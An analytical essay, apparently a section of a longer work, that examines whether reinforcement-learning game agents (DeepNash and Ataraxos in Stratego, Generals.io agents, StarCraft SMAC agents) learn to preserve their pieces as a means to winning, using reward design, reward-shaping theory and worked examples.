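Chess and Go players can see everything on the board, but Stratego players can see only where the enemy's pieces stand, not what they are. A player who loses a fight learns the identity of the piece that won it, so an agent can have a good reason to give up a piece to learn what an enemy piece is. Hidden identities also make an agent's caution harder to interpret, because an agent that keeps a piece out of a fight may be protecting the piece or only keeping its identity secret.

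### Strength and secrecy

Before play begins, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10-by-10 board. Thirty-three can move and have a rank from 1 (the Spy) to 10 (the Marshal). The Flag and six Bombs cannot move. Players take turns moving one piece, usually by one square, and moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle. The players then reveal both pieces and remove the lower-ranked one, or both if the ranks are equal. A Bomb defeats any attacker except a Miner (rank 3), and the Spy defeats the Marshal if the Spy attacks.

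A player wins by capturing the enemy's Flag or by leaving the enemy with no legal move. The rules therefore require a little force preservation, but keeping one piece that can still move is enough.

A piece is useful both for its strength and for the enemy's ignorance of it. A General (9) that captures a Captain (6) wins material but is revealed, so the enemy can keep weaker pieces away from it and hunt it with the Marshal. An ordinary move also reveals information, because Bombs and the Flag cannot move. At the start, an enemy who knows nothing else should give any piece a 17.5 per cent chance of being a Bomb or the Flag. Once the piece moves, that chance falls to zero, and the chance that it is a Scout (2) rises from 20 per cent to about 24. A Scout can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line, but moving more than one square at a time reveals that it is a Scout.

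Stratego games are also long, averaging more than 380 moves compared with about 40 in chess, according to Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*. A training algorithm has to connect information kept hidden in the opening with a win hundreds of moves later.

### DeepNash and its reward

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego entirely by self-play and without looking ahead. In games with hidden information, self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies. If an agent bluffs too often, the copy it plays against learns to attack the bluffing piece. The agent then gives up bluffing, so the copy stops checking for bluffs, and bluffing works again.

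DeepNash's training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, damps these cycles. It penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy, lets it play itself until its policy settles, makes the settled policy the new reference, and repeats. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The player who has just moved receives:

r − η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

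Here r is the reward from the game, π(a) is the probability that the current policy gives to the chosen move, π_ref(a) is the probability under the reference policy, and η is 0.2. The opponent receives its own game reward, with the penalty added as a bonus. Choosing a move that the current policy makes twice as likely as the reference did lowers the player's reward by about 0.14. The term shrinks to zero as the policy and its reference converge.

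DeepNash's penalty doesn't accidentally reward the agent for preserving its pieces. On the agent's own moves, the penalty's best possible average is zero, however many moves are available. A bonus for being unpredictable, by contrast, would give the agent a reason to keep its pieces, because more pieces give it more moves to choose from.

Whether r included a reward for captures matters more. According to *Stratego Master*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, DeepNash received a reward for taking a piece and a larger one for winning. That would make DeepNash a poor example of force preservation learned as a means to winning. One player's gain in Stratego is the other's loss, so a reward for capturing pieces would also be a penalty for losing them.

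The summary is almost certainly wrong. Perolat and colleagues describe no reward for captures. They mention reward shaping only as a trick other teams used, and they consider it hard to tune and lacking in theoretical foundations. Their notation allows for a reward on every turn, which may have caused the misunderstanding.

Apart from the temporary penalty, DeepNash's reward very probably depended only on winning or losing. The DeepNash paper doesn't give the reward values, but it treats a value estimate of 0.403 as a win rate of about 70 per cent. This fits a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, because if draws are rare, the win rate is then (1 + 0.403)/2, or 0.70. If captures were also rewarded, the estimate would include the captures still to come, and this conversion wouldn't work.

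DeepNash had no human games to copy, but its designers added some hand-written rules after training. One rule discards a move if even an optimistic look two steps ahead puts its value clearly below that of the current position. This must prevent some pointless losses of pieces, but it relies on the learned value function and affected less than 1.5 per cent of DeepNash's turns against people. Another rule keeps better track of what the opponent could have worked out about DeepNash's pieces, which helps it avoid inconsistent bluffs. Neither rule requires DeepNash to save a piece or keep one secret. It therefore learned the value of pieces and secrets unprompted, although the rules may have improved how it used that knowledge.

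### What DeepNash gave up, and for what

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site. Perolat and colleagues describe a position from one of these games in which DeepNash had lost a Major (7) and a Colonel (8), while its opponent still had every piece of those ranks and above. However, the opponent had revealed its Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors, while none of DeepNash's remaining pieces had been in a battle and only two had moved. The value function rated this position at 0.403, and DeepNash went on to win.

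*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), a post on DeepMind's website, says that DeepNash "sacrificed" these pieces and located the opponent's strongest ones as a result. The paper says only that DeepNash lost them. When a Major attacks an unknown piece and loses to a General, a failed gamble looks the same afterwards as deliberate scouting. The value estimate shows that DeepNash rated the information highly once it had it. To show that the losses were worth accepting, we would also need the estimates from before each attack, averaged over the pieces the attacker might have met. AlphaZero's sacrifices are easier to interpret, because it could see what it was giving up and what it would get.

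In another position, DeepNash could capture a Captain with its General, but its policy gives that move zero probability and chooses among three others. Perolat and colleagues think this is probably because hiding the General's identity is worth more than a Captain. That explanation is reasonable, and the position shows that DeepNash doesn't take material whenever it can. But secrecy is hard to separate from preservation here, because hiding the General's rank also helps protect it from the opponent's Marshal.

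The bluffs involve similar trades. In one game, DeepNash chased a Colonel with an unrevealed Scout, as if the Scout were the Marshal. The opponent brought up the Spy to ambush it and lost the Spy. DeepNash had risked one of its weakest pieces and removed the piece most dangerous to its strongest. In another game, it moved its Marshal in a way that suggested a weaker piece, and an enemy Colonel attacked and was lost. In a third, it placed a Scout near the enemy Marshal, where the Scout looked like a Spy. A few moves later, this let DeepNash's Major capture a Lieutenant (5) that could otherwise have taken the Scout and exposed the bluff. Perolat and colleagues point out that words such as "bluffing" describe how a person might interpret the moves, so these games are not evidence that DeepNash represents its opponent's beliefs.

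DeepNash's results against other programs also suggest that material is not the best guide to winning. The program Celsius1.1 lost 97.9 per cent of its 800 games against DeepNash and won the rest. In most of its wins, Celsius1.1 used a high-ranking piece to capture as much as possible early on. This strategy usually failed, but sometimes it gained enough material to win.

These positions are a selection, so they don't show how often DeepNash makes such trades. There is also some doubt about how well DeepNash played, so some of its unusual choices may have been mistakes. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most Stratego players had left Gravon by 2022 and that DeepNash's opponents there were far below the top level. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration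 games and lost nine, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it faced.

### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues developed a much stronger program, Ataraxos. In July 2025, it played 20 games against four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reported that the work appeared in the 1 October 2026 issue of *Nature*. Ataraxos needed about 160 million games of self-play, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash, and its training cost less than $8,000.

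The simulator rewards the agent only when the game ends, giving 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training also penalises the agent for straying too far from random play, but this penalty applies only to the current choice of move, so it can't reward the agent for reaching positions in which it has more pieces.

One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. To evaluate a move, the training algorithm compares the network's estimate of the position before the move with a weighted average of its later estimates. The weights are one half for the agent's next turn, one quarter for the turn after that, and so on. This is close to the skirmish example in the first section. If the network gives up a Scout on move 50, the algorithm evaluates that move mainly by the network's estimates over the next few turns.

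After this training, a third network, the belief network, learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from the course of the game. Before each move, Ataraxos uses it to generate possible arrangements of those pieces. It then plays out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each and, for each possible first move, averages the value estimates of the final positions. A difference of 0.05 between two moves' averages equals only 2.5 percentage points of winning probability, but other things being equal, it makes Ataraxos about ten times as likely to play the higher-rated move. A capture affects the choice only if it changes these estimates.

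Sokota and colleagues also tested what the belief network contributes. The program's rating on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, was 2095 without search and 2218 with it. When the search instead used guesses that assumed the opponent moved at random, the rating was 2148. More than half of the improvement therefore seems to come from inferring the opponent's hidden pieces well, although the margins of error overlap.

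Ataraxos meets the three conditions for unprompted behaviour, but its designers gave it more help than AlphaZero had. Its input records which pieces have threatened, avoided or declined to attack others, and how each lost piece was eliminated. About a fifth of the input describes "protection" moves, in which a player responds to a threat by bringing up a piece that could capture the attacker in return. This makes it easier for the network to learn when protecting a piece is useful. But as with KataGo's extra predictions, the designers did not reward the network for keeping pieces.

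### Why the Flag is sometimes left in the open

Guarding the Flag is part of the objective, but neither program always guards it as strongly as possible. DeepNash nearly always puts it on the back row, often behind Bombs, but occasionally leaves it without them. Ataraxos encloses it in Bombs about two-thirds of the time. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on DeepNash, thinks it is good play to leave the Flag unguarded occasionally because this makes the endgame harder for the opponent.

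A small example shows why this can be right. The table gives the defender's chance of winning. The numbers are invented, and I would not read them as estimates for real Stratego, but they give the same two-thirds as Ataraxos.

| | Enemy attacks the Bombs | Enemy searches elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flag behind the Bombs | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Flag somewhere else | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the defender always puts the Flag behind the Bombs, a regular opponent learns to attack the Bombs, and the defender wins half the time. If the defender puts it there two-thirds of the time, the defender's chance of winning is 0.6 whether the opponent attacks the Bombs (⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.8) or attacks elsewhere (⅔ × 0.7 + ⅓ × 0.4). No other proportion guarantees as much. An agent trained towards an equilibrium should therefore sometimes give its most important piece a weaker guard, because an opponent can learn where to attack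 if the guard never varies.

### Saving pieces or avoiding battles

The best candidate for force preservation in Stratego is how Ataraxos uses its Scouts. Players who studied its games told Sokota and colleagues that it tended more than people do to keep Scouts until late in the game. A Scout probably becomes more useful as the board empties, because it can travel further and each remaining unknown piece matters more. Keeping Scouts for later would then be an instrumental subgoal, at least on the weak reading.

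Players also noticed that Ataraxos tends to place its high-ranking pieces at or near the front. If it valued pieces by rank, we would expect it to send the Scouts forward and keep the Marshal safe. It seems to save pieces according to when they will be useful. But an unrevealed Scout can also pass for a Marshal, so some of its value late in the game may come from bluffing. These are players' impressions, not backed by counts. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* archives all 20 games online, so anyone could check how long each side's Scouts survived.

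The programs' general caution is weaker evidence. In self-play, Ataraxos draws far more often than people do against each other, and its games are much longer. Its games against Niemeijer averaged about 610 moves and ranged from 165 to 1,420. Long games with few battles leave more pieces on the board, but an agent can play them for reasons other than preserving its pieces.

The value of a draw can make an agent appear to preserve its pieces. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If attacking wins 40 per cent of the time and loses the rest, its expected reward is −0.2, so waiting for a draw is better. An agent that waits will keep all its pieces, though their survival plays no part in the choice. Players saw Ataraxos do this in its eleventh game against Niemeijer, where it accepted a draw in the opening because making progress would have had a negative expected value. If a draw counted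 as a loss, the same calculation would favour attacking, and most of this apparent preservation should disappear.

The agent may also lose nothing by delaying. DeepNash's value estimates, like AlphaZero's, used no discounting. It often moved a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker one, and sometimes drew games it could have won. Its designers limited these threats and altered its input to make a draw by inactivity appear closer than it was. After 100 of the permitted 200 quiet moves, DeepNash played as if there had been 150.

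Sokota and colleagues dealt with the problem during training by ending games as draws after 100 moves without a battle, although the limit in the match was 200. Training with the shorter limit worked better, possibly because it discouraged stalling. How cautious these agents look therefore depends partly on this rule.

Ataraxos isn't timid in general, however. Players described gambles that people would consider arrogant and bluffs they would consider too risky. It drew none of its 40 games against visitors to the 2025 World Championship, winning 38 and losing two, but it drew a fifth of its games against Niemeijer and often drew against itself. We would expect this if it avoids battles when a strong opponent has left it no good ones. A fixed reluctance to risk pieces should have produced some draws against weaker players too.

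A more direct test would compare pieces that differ only in secrecy. An agent that still keeps a revealed General away from even trades is probably protecting the piece rather than its secrecy. Researchers could also adapt the method that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero and predict the network's value estimates from the numbers of hidden and revealed pieces of each rank. The weights would show how much strength and secrecy each add to the estimated value. Ataraxos's code is public, so this should be possible.

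### Barrage: the same method with eight pieces

Sokota and colleagues also trained a version of Ataraxos for Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per side in which, they say, good play involves more risk. They used the same basic method, kind of reward and 100-move limit. The table compares its results with those in the full game.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
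| Full game, with search | Pim Niemeijer | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Full game, with search | Championship visitors | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Barrage, no search | Axel Hangg | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Barrage, no search | Sébastien Crot | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Barrage, no search | Pim Niemeijer | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Barrage, with search | Pim Niemeijer | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Ataraxos's results against Niemeijer are consistent with riskier play in Barrage than in the full game. They drew eight of their 100 Barrage games, compared with four of 20 in the full game, and Ataraxos lost far more often in Barrage. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 67 per cent in Barrage with search and 85 per cent in the full game. This is evidence against the idea that the training method made agents cautious in every game or reluctant to lose pieces, because such an effect should show in Barrage, where each piece is an eighth of the army instead of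 a fortieth.

The comparison is rough because four draws are too few to establish a rate, and Niemeijer had played 50 Barrage games against a similar version before he faced the one with search. Barrage also changes several things at once. With fewer pieces, a player has less to hide and fewer low-value pieces to sacrifice to find out what the enemy has, so attacking before learning much may work better. The results fit an agent whose caution depends on what wins, but they can't separate the value of its pieces from the value of its hidden information.

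## Generals.io: one game trained with and without a reward for material

Ataraxos learned Stratego from the result alone, so its games can't show how a reward for material would have changed its play. That comparison is possible in Generals.io, where researchers at Charles University in Prague first rewarded agents only for winning, then added a reward for being ahead in material. They later went back to rewarding only wins and gave the agents far more experience.

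### Armies, land and castles

Generals.io is an online game played on a grid. In the one-on-one version, each player starts with a single cell, the general, and wins by capturing the other player's. On each half-second turn, a player can move units from one cell to a neighbouring one, taking either half of them or all but one. The general produces a unit every two turns, and every 50 turns each cell a player owns gains a unit. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and units.

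The map also has neutral castles, each defended by 40 to 49 units. A captured castle produces units as fast as a general does. Capturing one with 40 defenders uses up 40 units, which the castle replaces in about 80 turns, so this is worthwhile only for a player who can survive that long with a smaller army.

When one army attacks another, the game subtracts the smaller from the larger, so both sides lose the same number of units. A player therefore preserves an army mostly by choosing which fights to take. An even trade helps the player who is ahead. If a player with 100 units trades 40 against an opponent with 80, the armies shrink to 60 and 40, and the larger army goes from 1.25 to 1.5 times the size of the smaller. A good player should tend to seek such trades when ahead and avoid them when behind.

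### A reward for winning produced an aggressive agent

The first agent began with behaviour cloning. From 347,000 recorded games, Straka and Schmid kept 16,320 that included at least one highly rated player and trained a network on them for three hours (*Artificial Generals Intelligence*, 2025). Straka writes in his account of the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, that the cloned agent was good enough for roughly the top 150 on the public ladder.

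The agent then improved by self-play, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This made it stronger but also "overly aggressive", in Straka and Schmid's words. It spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking. It beat the cloned agent in 68.8 per cent of 2,000 games and reached about the top 100, but experienced players who defended well could hold off its attacks and win.

The agent rewarded only for winning did not learn to preserve its forces. If anything, training moved it away from whatever caution it had copied from people. Straka calls the aggressive style a local optimum, meaning that every small change to it makes the agent play worse, although a very different style would be better. Attacking worked well enough that training kept reinforcing it. A slower plan presumably helps little until the agent can expand, defend and also use its larger army later.

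### Adding a reward for material

Straka and Schmid's remedy was potential-based shaping. They gave every situation a number, its potential, which is high when the agent is ahead in material:

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Each term is the logarithm of the agent's count divided by the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The logarithm makes the measure symmetric, so having twice the opponent's army counts for as much as having half of it counts against. After each move, the agent receives the usual reward plus the change in potential:

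shaped reward = r + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

An agent gets a small immediate reward for taking land and a small penalty for wasting part of its army. Because the army term is a ratio, the bonus also rewards even trades when the agent is ahead and penalises them when it is behind. It therefore encourages roughly the selective caution that suits the game's rules.

According to Straka and Schmid, the shaped agent built up a material advantage and avoided unnecessary risks. It beat the unshaped agent in 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games.

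The shaped agent's 71.9 per cent win rate against the aggressive agent probably overstates how much better it had become in general. The aggressive agent beat the cloned one in 68.8 per cent of games, so if strength could be measured on a single scale, the shaped agent should have beaten the cloned one in about 85 per cent. It won 73.6 per cent. Some of its advantage seems to have come from being well suited to beating aggressive opponents.

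The agent reached the top 25 on the ladder after both the shaping and a further stage of training against a pool of three earlier versions. Straka thinks the shaping caused most of the climb from the top 100, but he doesn't give a ladder position for the shaped agent without the pool.

The shaped agent had been prompted to take care of its army, because its reward included the army's size and it had first learned from human games. In one recorded game, the final agent kept capturing castles without reacting to an attack. Straka and Schmid describe this as one of several "modes" the agent could get stuck in, including attack and defence, and such failures were rare. Because the agent could get stuck in other modes too, the shaping may not explain this failure, even though castles had the largest weight in the potential.

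### Why the bonus leaves the best policies unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of this form doesn't change which policies are best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short version of the proof, which needs only addition. Most other bonuses for material risk making an agent value material for its own sake.

Take a game of three moves, and write Φ₀ for the potential at the start, Φ₁ after the first move, and so on. With discounting, the bonuses add up to:

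(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Everything in the middle cancels. The first bracket adds γΦ₁ and the second subtracts it, and the same happens to γ²Φ₂. In a game of T moves, the total is γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀, however long the game lasts. If the designers set the potential of every finished game to zero, only −Φ₀ is left:

total shaped reward = total ordinary reward − Φ₀

Φ₀ depends on the agent's starting situation, not on what it does afterwards. Suppose attacking has an expected reward of 0.2, expanding has 0.4, and Φ₀ is 0.1. Shaping lowers the expected rewards to 0.1 and 0.3, and expanding is still better by 0.2. The same argument applies from any point in the game, so shaping doesn't change the best move in any position. It also applies against any fixed opponent, so the best reply to each opponent stays the same, and therefore so does any Nash equilibrium.

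An agent that takes some land, loses it and takes it again collects a bonus each time it gains the land, but gives the bonus back whenever it loses the land. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no policy can raise its total by repeating such a loop, even if some of the steps earn large bonuses. The theorem also has a converse. If a bonus depends only on the move from one situation to the next, and must be safe whatever the game's rules and rewards, it has to take this form, apart from a rescaling of the whole reward.

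*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee requires a potential of zero in every final situation. Otherwise, a term for the final material would remain and act as a real survival bonus. An agent with a discount factor of 1 would then get more reward for winning with a large army than with a small one, and might delay capturing the enemy general while it collected more units.

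### Why it changed the agent anyway

The proof applies to the best policies, and a training run of limited length may never reach one. Shaping can still affect which policies the agent learns during training and which one it ends with.

The temporal-difference residual from the first section shows how. With shaping, it becomes:

δ = r + γΦ(next) − Φ(present) + γV(next) − V(present)

If the value function has learned the correct values, the shaping bonus makes no difference. Under shaping, the correct value of a situation is its ordinary value minus its potential. When we put that into the formula, the potentials cancel and leave the ordinary residual.

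The other extreme is an untrained value function that gives zero everywhere. Without shaping, δ is zero at every move before the last, so the agent learns nothing from those moves. With shaping, δ is the change in potential, so the algorithm immediately starts to reinforce moves that gain material. An unshaped agent whose value function started out equal to Φ would learn in the same way. Wiewiora proved a general version of this in 2003, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) summarises the result by calling shaping equivalent to a thoughtful choice of starting point.

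The first Generals.io agent depended heavily on its value function. To evaluate a move, its training algorithm added up the residuals that came after it, giving each one 0.95 times the weight of the one before. A residual 20 moves later had a weight of about 0.36, and one 200 moves later about 0.00004. So when the agent lost units early in a long game, the final defeat had almost no direct effect on how the algorithm evaluated the moves that lost them. Unless the value function already reflected the damage, the change in potential was the only timely signal.

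Straka and Schmid had also trained its value function to predict the winners of human games, so it presumably rated material fairly well from the start. In that case, the shaped agent at first counted material twice, through the human-trained estimate and through the bonus, until its value function adjusted.

Straka reports that runs with different weights on land, army and castles produced visibly different players. One expanded harder, another hoarded its army, and another went for castles. All comfortably beat the unshaped agent. In theory, the choice of weights doesn't change which policies are best. The styles probably differed because the runs stopped well short of the best play and still reflected their starting points, though the game may instead have several equally good styles. Someone who saw only the army-hoarding agent could easily have thought it had discovered force preservation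 by itself.

### Training from scratch to win

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained the second agent from random weights, without the human games, material bonus or pool of past opponents used to train the first. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 if a game reached 2,048 turns.

An agent that moves at random on a full-sized map almost never finds the enemy general, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. To solve this, Straka and colleagues started with the generals only two to six steps apart and moved them further apart each time the agent could win at least 60 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random. They also built a faster simulator, which runs more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor, compared with a few thousand for the old one.

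In his account, Straka puts the training at 260 billion steps. The settings in the paper imply only about 40 billion turns, because each of four processors played 512 games for 512 turns in each of 38,000 training rounds. Even the lower figure is about 280 times the 143 million samples he gives for the first agent.

The paper's first version, from June 2026, reported that the agent had 199 wins and 70 losses against the two strongest human players. The October revision combines those players' alternate accounts and includes later games, giving records of 189–67 against one and 32–18 against the other. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly ladder standings during its two-month trial. It won 22 of 23 games against the final version of the first agent and lost the other because of a connection failure.

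This agent meets all three conditions for unprompted behaviour. Its input includes each side's total land and army and a record of changes in the opponent's totals, but nothing about how much land or army is worth. Training adds a bonus for unpredictable moves, but, as in Ataraxos, this bonus can't reward the agent for keeping more units.

### Whether shaping hurts an agent with more training

In the June version, Straka and colleagues went further and claimed that shaping had become harmful. They compared three runs with each reward, and the shaped agents became unstable late in training while the win-only agents kept improving. They explained that shaping pushes an agent towards situations with a lot of material, which are not necessarily the ones that win. The same claim appears in Straka's account.

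The October revision reports the opposite. It describes eight new runs, four with each reward, which used a smaller network than the final agent's and a smaller map. The bonus covered land and army, with a weight of 0.3 each, but not castles. The shaped agents were behind on average for the first 1,500 rounds of training. From 2,500 to 6,000 rounds, each one was ahead of the win-only agent that started from the same random seed. At 5,000 rounds, the shaped agents won 75 per cent of direct games. By 10,000 rounds, their average lead had fallen from 149 Elo points to 93, and they won 65 per cent of direct games. Two of the four pairs were then level, and the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points in the other two.

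The newer result deserves more weight because it uses more runs and the paper documents it in much more detail. It also fits the theory better. A bonus that leaves the best policies unchanged can only speed up or disrupt learning, so the June explanation applies at most to agents that hadn't finished learning. If shaping mainly provides a better starting point, we would expect the average lead to shrink, as it did. But two of the four leads persisted, so this explanation is far from certain.

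Strong play does not require shaping, since the agent that beat the top players was trained without it. The October comparison does not settle what shaping would do at full scale, because it stopped after about 2.6 billion turns, a fifteenth of the final agent's training.

The shaped agents were behind for about their first 390 million turns, which is odd because the first agent had gained a great deal from shaping with only 143 million samples in all. If shaping simply made up for a lack of experience, it should have helped most at the beginning. One possible reason for the slow start is that the new agents began with the generals almost next to each other, where a quick attack wins and material hardly matters. The missing castle term may have made things worse. If both players have 100 units and one spends 40 on a castle, that player's potential drops by nearly 0.3 at once and recovers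 only as the castle produces new units.

The amount of training clearly matters, but its effect depends on where the agent started. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a win-only reward makes an agent reckless after a little training and careful after a lot.

### What else changed between the two agents

More experience is only one of the differences between the aggressive agent of 2025 and the champion of 2026.

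| | Win-only agent, 2025 | Shaped agent, 2025 | Win-only agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Human games | Human games | Random settings |
| Reward | Result | Result and material | Result |
| Network | Convolutional | Convolutional | Transformer |
| Part trained by self-play | Final layers | Final layers | Whole network |
| First training maps | Full-sized | Full-sized | Generals close together |

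Starting from human play may have kept the first agent from developing a different style. Its cloned policy could already gather an army and attack, and self-play could improve that style more easily than build a new one. An agent that starts from random moves has no existing style to unlearn, but it has to learn everything from scratch.

During self-play, Straka and Schmid froze most of the first agent's network and trained only the layers that produce its moves and value estimates, so the agent relied on features the network had learned while imitating people. If those features poorly captured, say, how exposed the general was, self-play couldn't improve them. But Straka says that updating the whole network barely helped at that stage, so the freezing was probably not the main problem.

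The new network may also have helped the agent defend. The old one processed the map through local patterns, and Straka and Schmid suspected that it couldn't calculate distances properly, since it sometimes got stuck in dead ends between mountains. The transformer, which Straka adapted from Ataraxos, can relate any two parts of the map directly. An agent that can calculate how long an enemy army will take to reach its general has less reason to risk attacking first.

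The better evidence about the reward comes from the two controlled comparisons, in which the shaped and unshaped agents had the same starting point and network. In both, shaping made agents with limited experience stronger. Only the 2025 comparison describes how the agents' style changed, and that description relies on the researchers' observations, without counts of units or trades.

### Discounting and the stalling loser

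Under a win-only reward, a discount factor below 1 can also make an agent look protective. Straka reports that a losing agent then stalls to delay its defeat when it should be taking risks to try to come back. Both agents used a discount factor of 1, a choice he rates as highly important.

The arithmetic bears him out. Suppose the agent is losing and the discount factor is 0.998 per turn, the value used in hide-and-seek. It can stake everything on an attack that ends the game in 50 turns and wins a quarter of the time. Or it can retreat around its general and lose for certain in 500 turns. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the options are worth:

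attack: (0.25 − 0.75) × 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ −0.45

retreat: −1 × 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ −0.37

The agent should retreat, even though retreating never wins, and should reject any such attack with less than about a 30 per cent chance of success. With a discount factor of 1, however, the attack is worth −0.5 and the retreat −1, so the agent should attack.

The retreating agent gets no reward for surviving, though to a spectator it would seem to be trying to stay alive. It keeps its units at home, guards its general and survives ten times as long as it otherwise might, because discounting makes a later penalty count for less. Discounting has the opposite effect on an agent that is winning, as in the skirmish in the first section, where fighting at once could be worth more than a more likely win much later. Straka reports that such an agent rushes to win and gives its opponent chances to come back.

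We can tell the two explanations apart by how the agent plays when it is winning. Under either explanation, it should be careful when it is losing. When it is winning, an agent that valued its own survival should still be careful, while one that discounts future rewards should be hasty.

Straka presents the effect as practical advice and gives no figures from agents trained with different discount factors, so its size in Generals.io is unknown. Even with a discount factor of 1, an agent that is losing has a reason to stall, because training counted games that reached 2,048 turns as draws, and a draw is better than a loss. But that limit is probably too distant to matter much, because the 10,000 ranked games that Straka and colleagues replayed to check their simulator averaged about 390 turns.

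### How the strongest agent treats its army

Nobody has yet reported how much the 2026 agent does to preserve its units. Straka and colleagues give win rates, ratings and training comparisons, but they don't measure the units it uses up, the trades it declines or the army it keeps near its general. They also examined the network's internals and found one component that tracks the likely position of the enemy general, but they report nothing similar for the agent's own army.

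We can therefore only infer that the new agent is cautious from its strength. The inference is reasonable, since good human players could beat the aggressive first agent by defending and building a lasting advantage, and the new agent usually beats the best of those players, so it must at least be hard to beat that way. But it could also be hard to beat because it attacks with far better timing and precision, while being just as willing to sacrifice its army as the first agent.

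Straka and colleagues released the replays of all 1,147 rated games from the two-month trial, which could be used to test whether the agent treats its army as a means to winning. The test would compare how often the agent starts an even trade when it is ahead and when it is behind. If it treats its army as a means to winning, it should trade much more readily when ahead. An agent with a general tendency to attack would trade about as often in both cases, and one that hoards units would avoid such trades even when they improved its chances. Comparing each side's battle losses would not help, because both sides lose the same number of units in every fight.

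## StarCraft: keeping units alive in small battles and full games

In Generals.io, a player preserves an army mainly by choosing which fights to take. In StarCraft II, a real-time science-fiction war game, a player can also save units during a fight by moving them well. Some researchers train agents on small battles between a few units, and others on the full game, in which players also gather resources, build bases and raise armies. The small battles give clearer evidence about preserving units, because the best-known agent for the full game first learned from human players.

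### Why a damaged unit is worth saving

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model of attrition during the First World War. It describes a battle in which every unit can fire at the enemy. If the two armies have A and B units left, they shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −αB

dB/dt = −βA

Here α is the number of A's units that each of B's units destroys per unit of time, and β is the same for A's units firing at B's. If we multiply the first equation by βA and the second by αB, both right-hand sides become −αβAB. Subtracting one from the other leaves zero, so this quantity stays constant throughout the battle:

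βA² − αB²

Under Lanchester's square law, an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers, but only in proportion to the quality of each unit. If ten units fight eight equally good ones to the end, the larger side wins with √(100 − 64) = 6 left. In Generals.io, where both sides lose equal numbers, it would have two left. If the larger side loses one unit before the battle, it ends with √(81 − 64), or about 4.1, which is nearly two fewer survivors.

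*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) restricts the square law to direct fire between two isolated armies without reinforcements. Many StarCraft battles are close enough to these conditions for the law to be useful, and *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) presents a method based on the law for predicting how they end.

The law counts only whole units, but a StarCraft unit with one hit point left fires as hard as a healthy one. A side therefore keeps more firepower when the same damage is spread over several units than when it all falls on one. Pulling a damaged unit out of range spreads the damage, because the enemy has to shoot at something else.

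Suppose two marines fight two others, everyone fires in simultaneous volleys, and each side targets one enemy at a time. According to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), a marine has 45 hit points and each of its shots removes 6. After three volleys, each side has one undamaged marine and one with 9 hit points. If nobody moves, the fourth volley kills both damaged marines, and the twelfth kills the other two.

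Now suppose one side pulls its damaged marine out of range before the fourth volley, and the enemy switches to the healthy one and keeps firing at it. The damaged marine later returns and fires as before. The result depends on how many volleys it misses while out of range.

| Volleys missed | Result for the side that withdraws its marine |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both sides wiped out |
| 1 or 2 | Wins, with 9 hit points left |
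| 3 | Wins, with 3 hit points left |
| 4 | Both sides wiped out |
| 5 or more | Loses |

A short retreat turns mutual destruction into a win, but the battle is lost if the marine stays away too long, because an absent marine is no more use than a dead one. The example favors the side that retreats, since a smarter enemy might chase the damaged marine or save its fire for when it returns. Still, an agent trained to win should learn to pull units back when they can soon fire again, rather than to keep them out of danger in general.

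### What the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge rewards

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of 14 small battles, usually called SMAC, that became a standard test for teams of learning agents. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, controls the enemy. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out. Running out of time counts as a defeat, so agents can't succeed just by running away.

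By default, the agents receive three kinds of reward:

- at each step, the damage they have just dealt to the enemy;
- 10 points for each enemy unit killed;
- 200 points for winning the battle.

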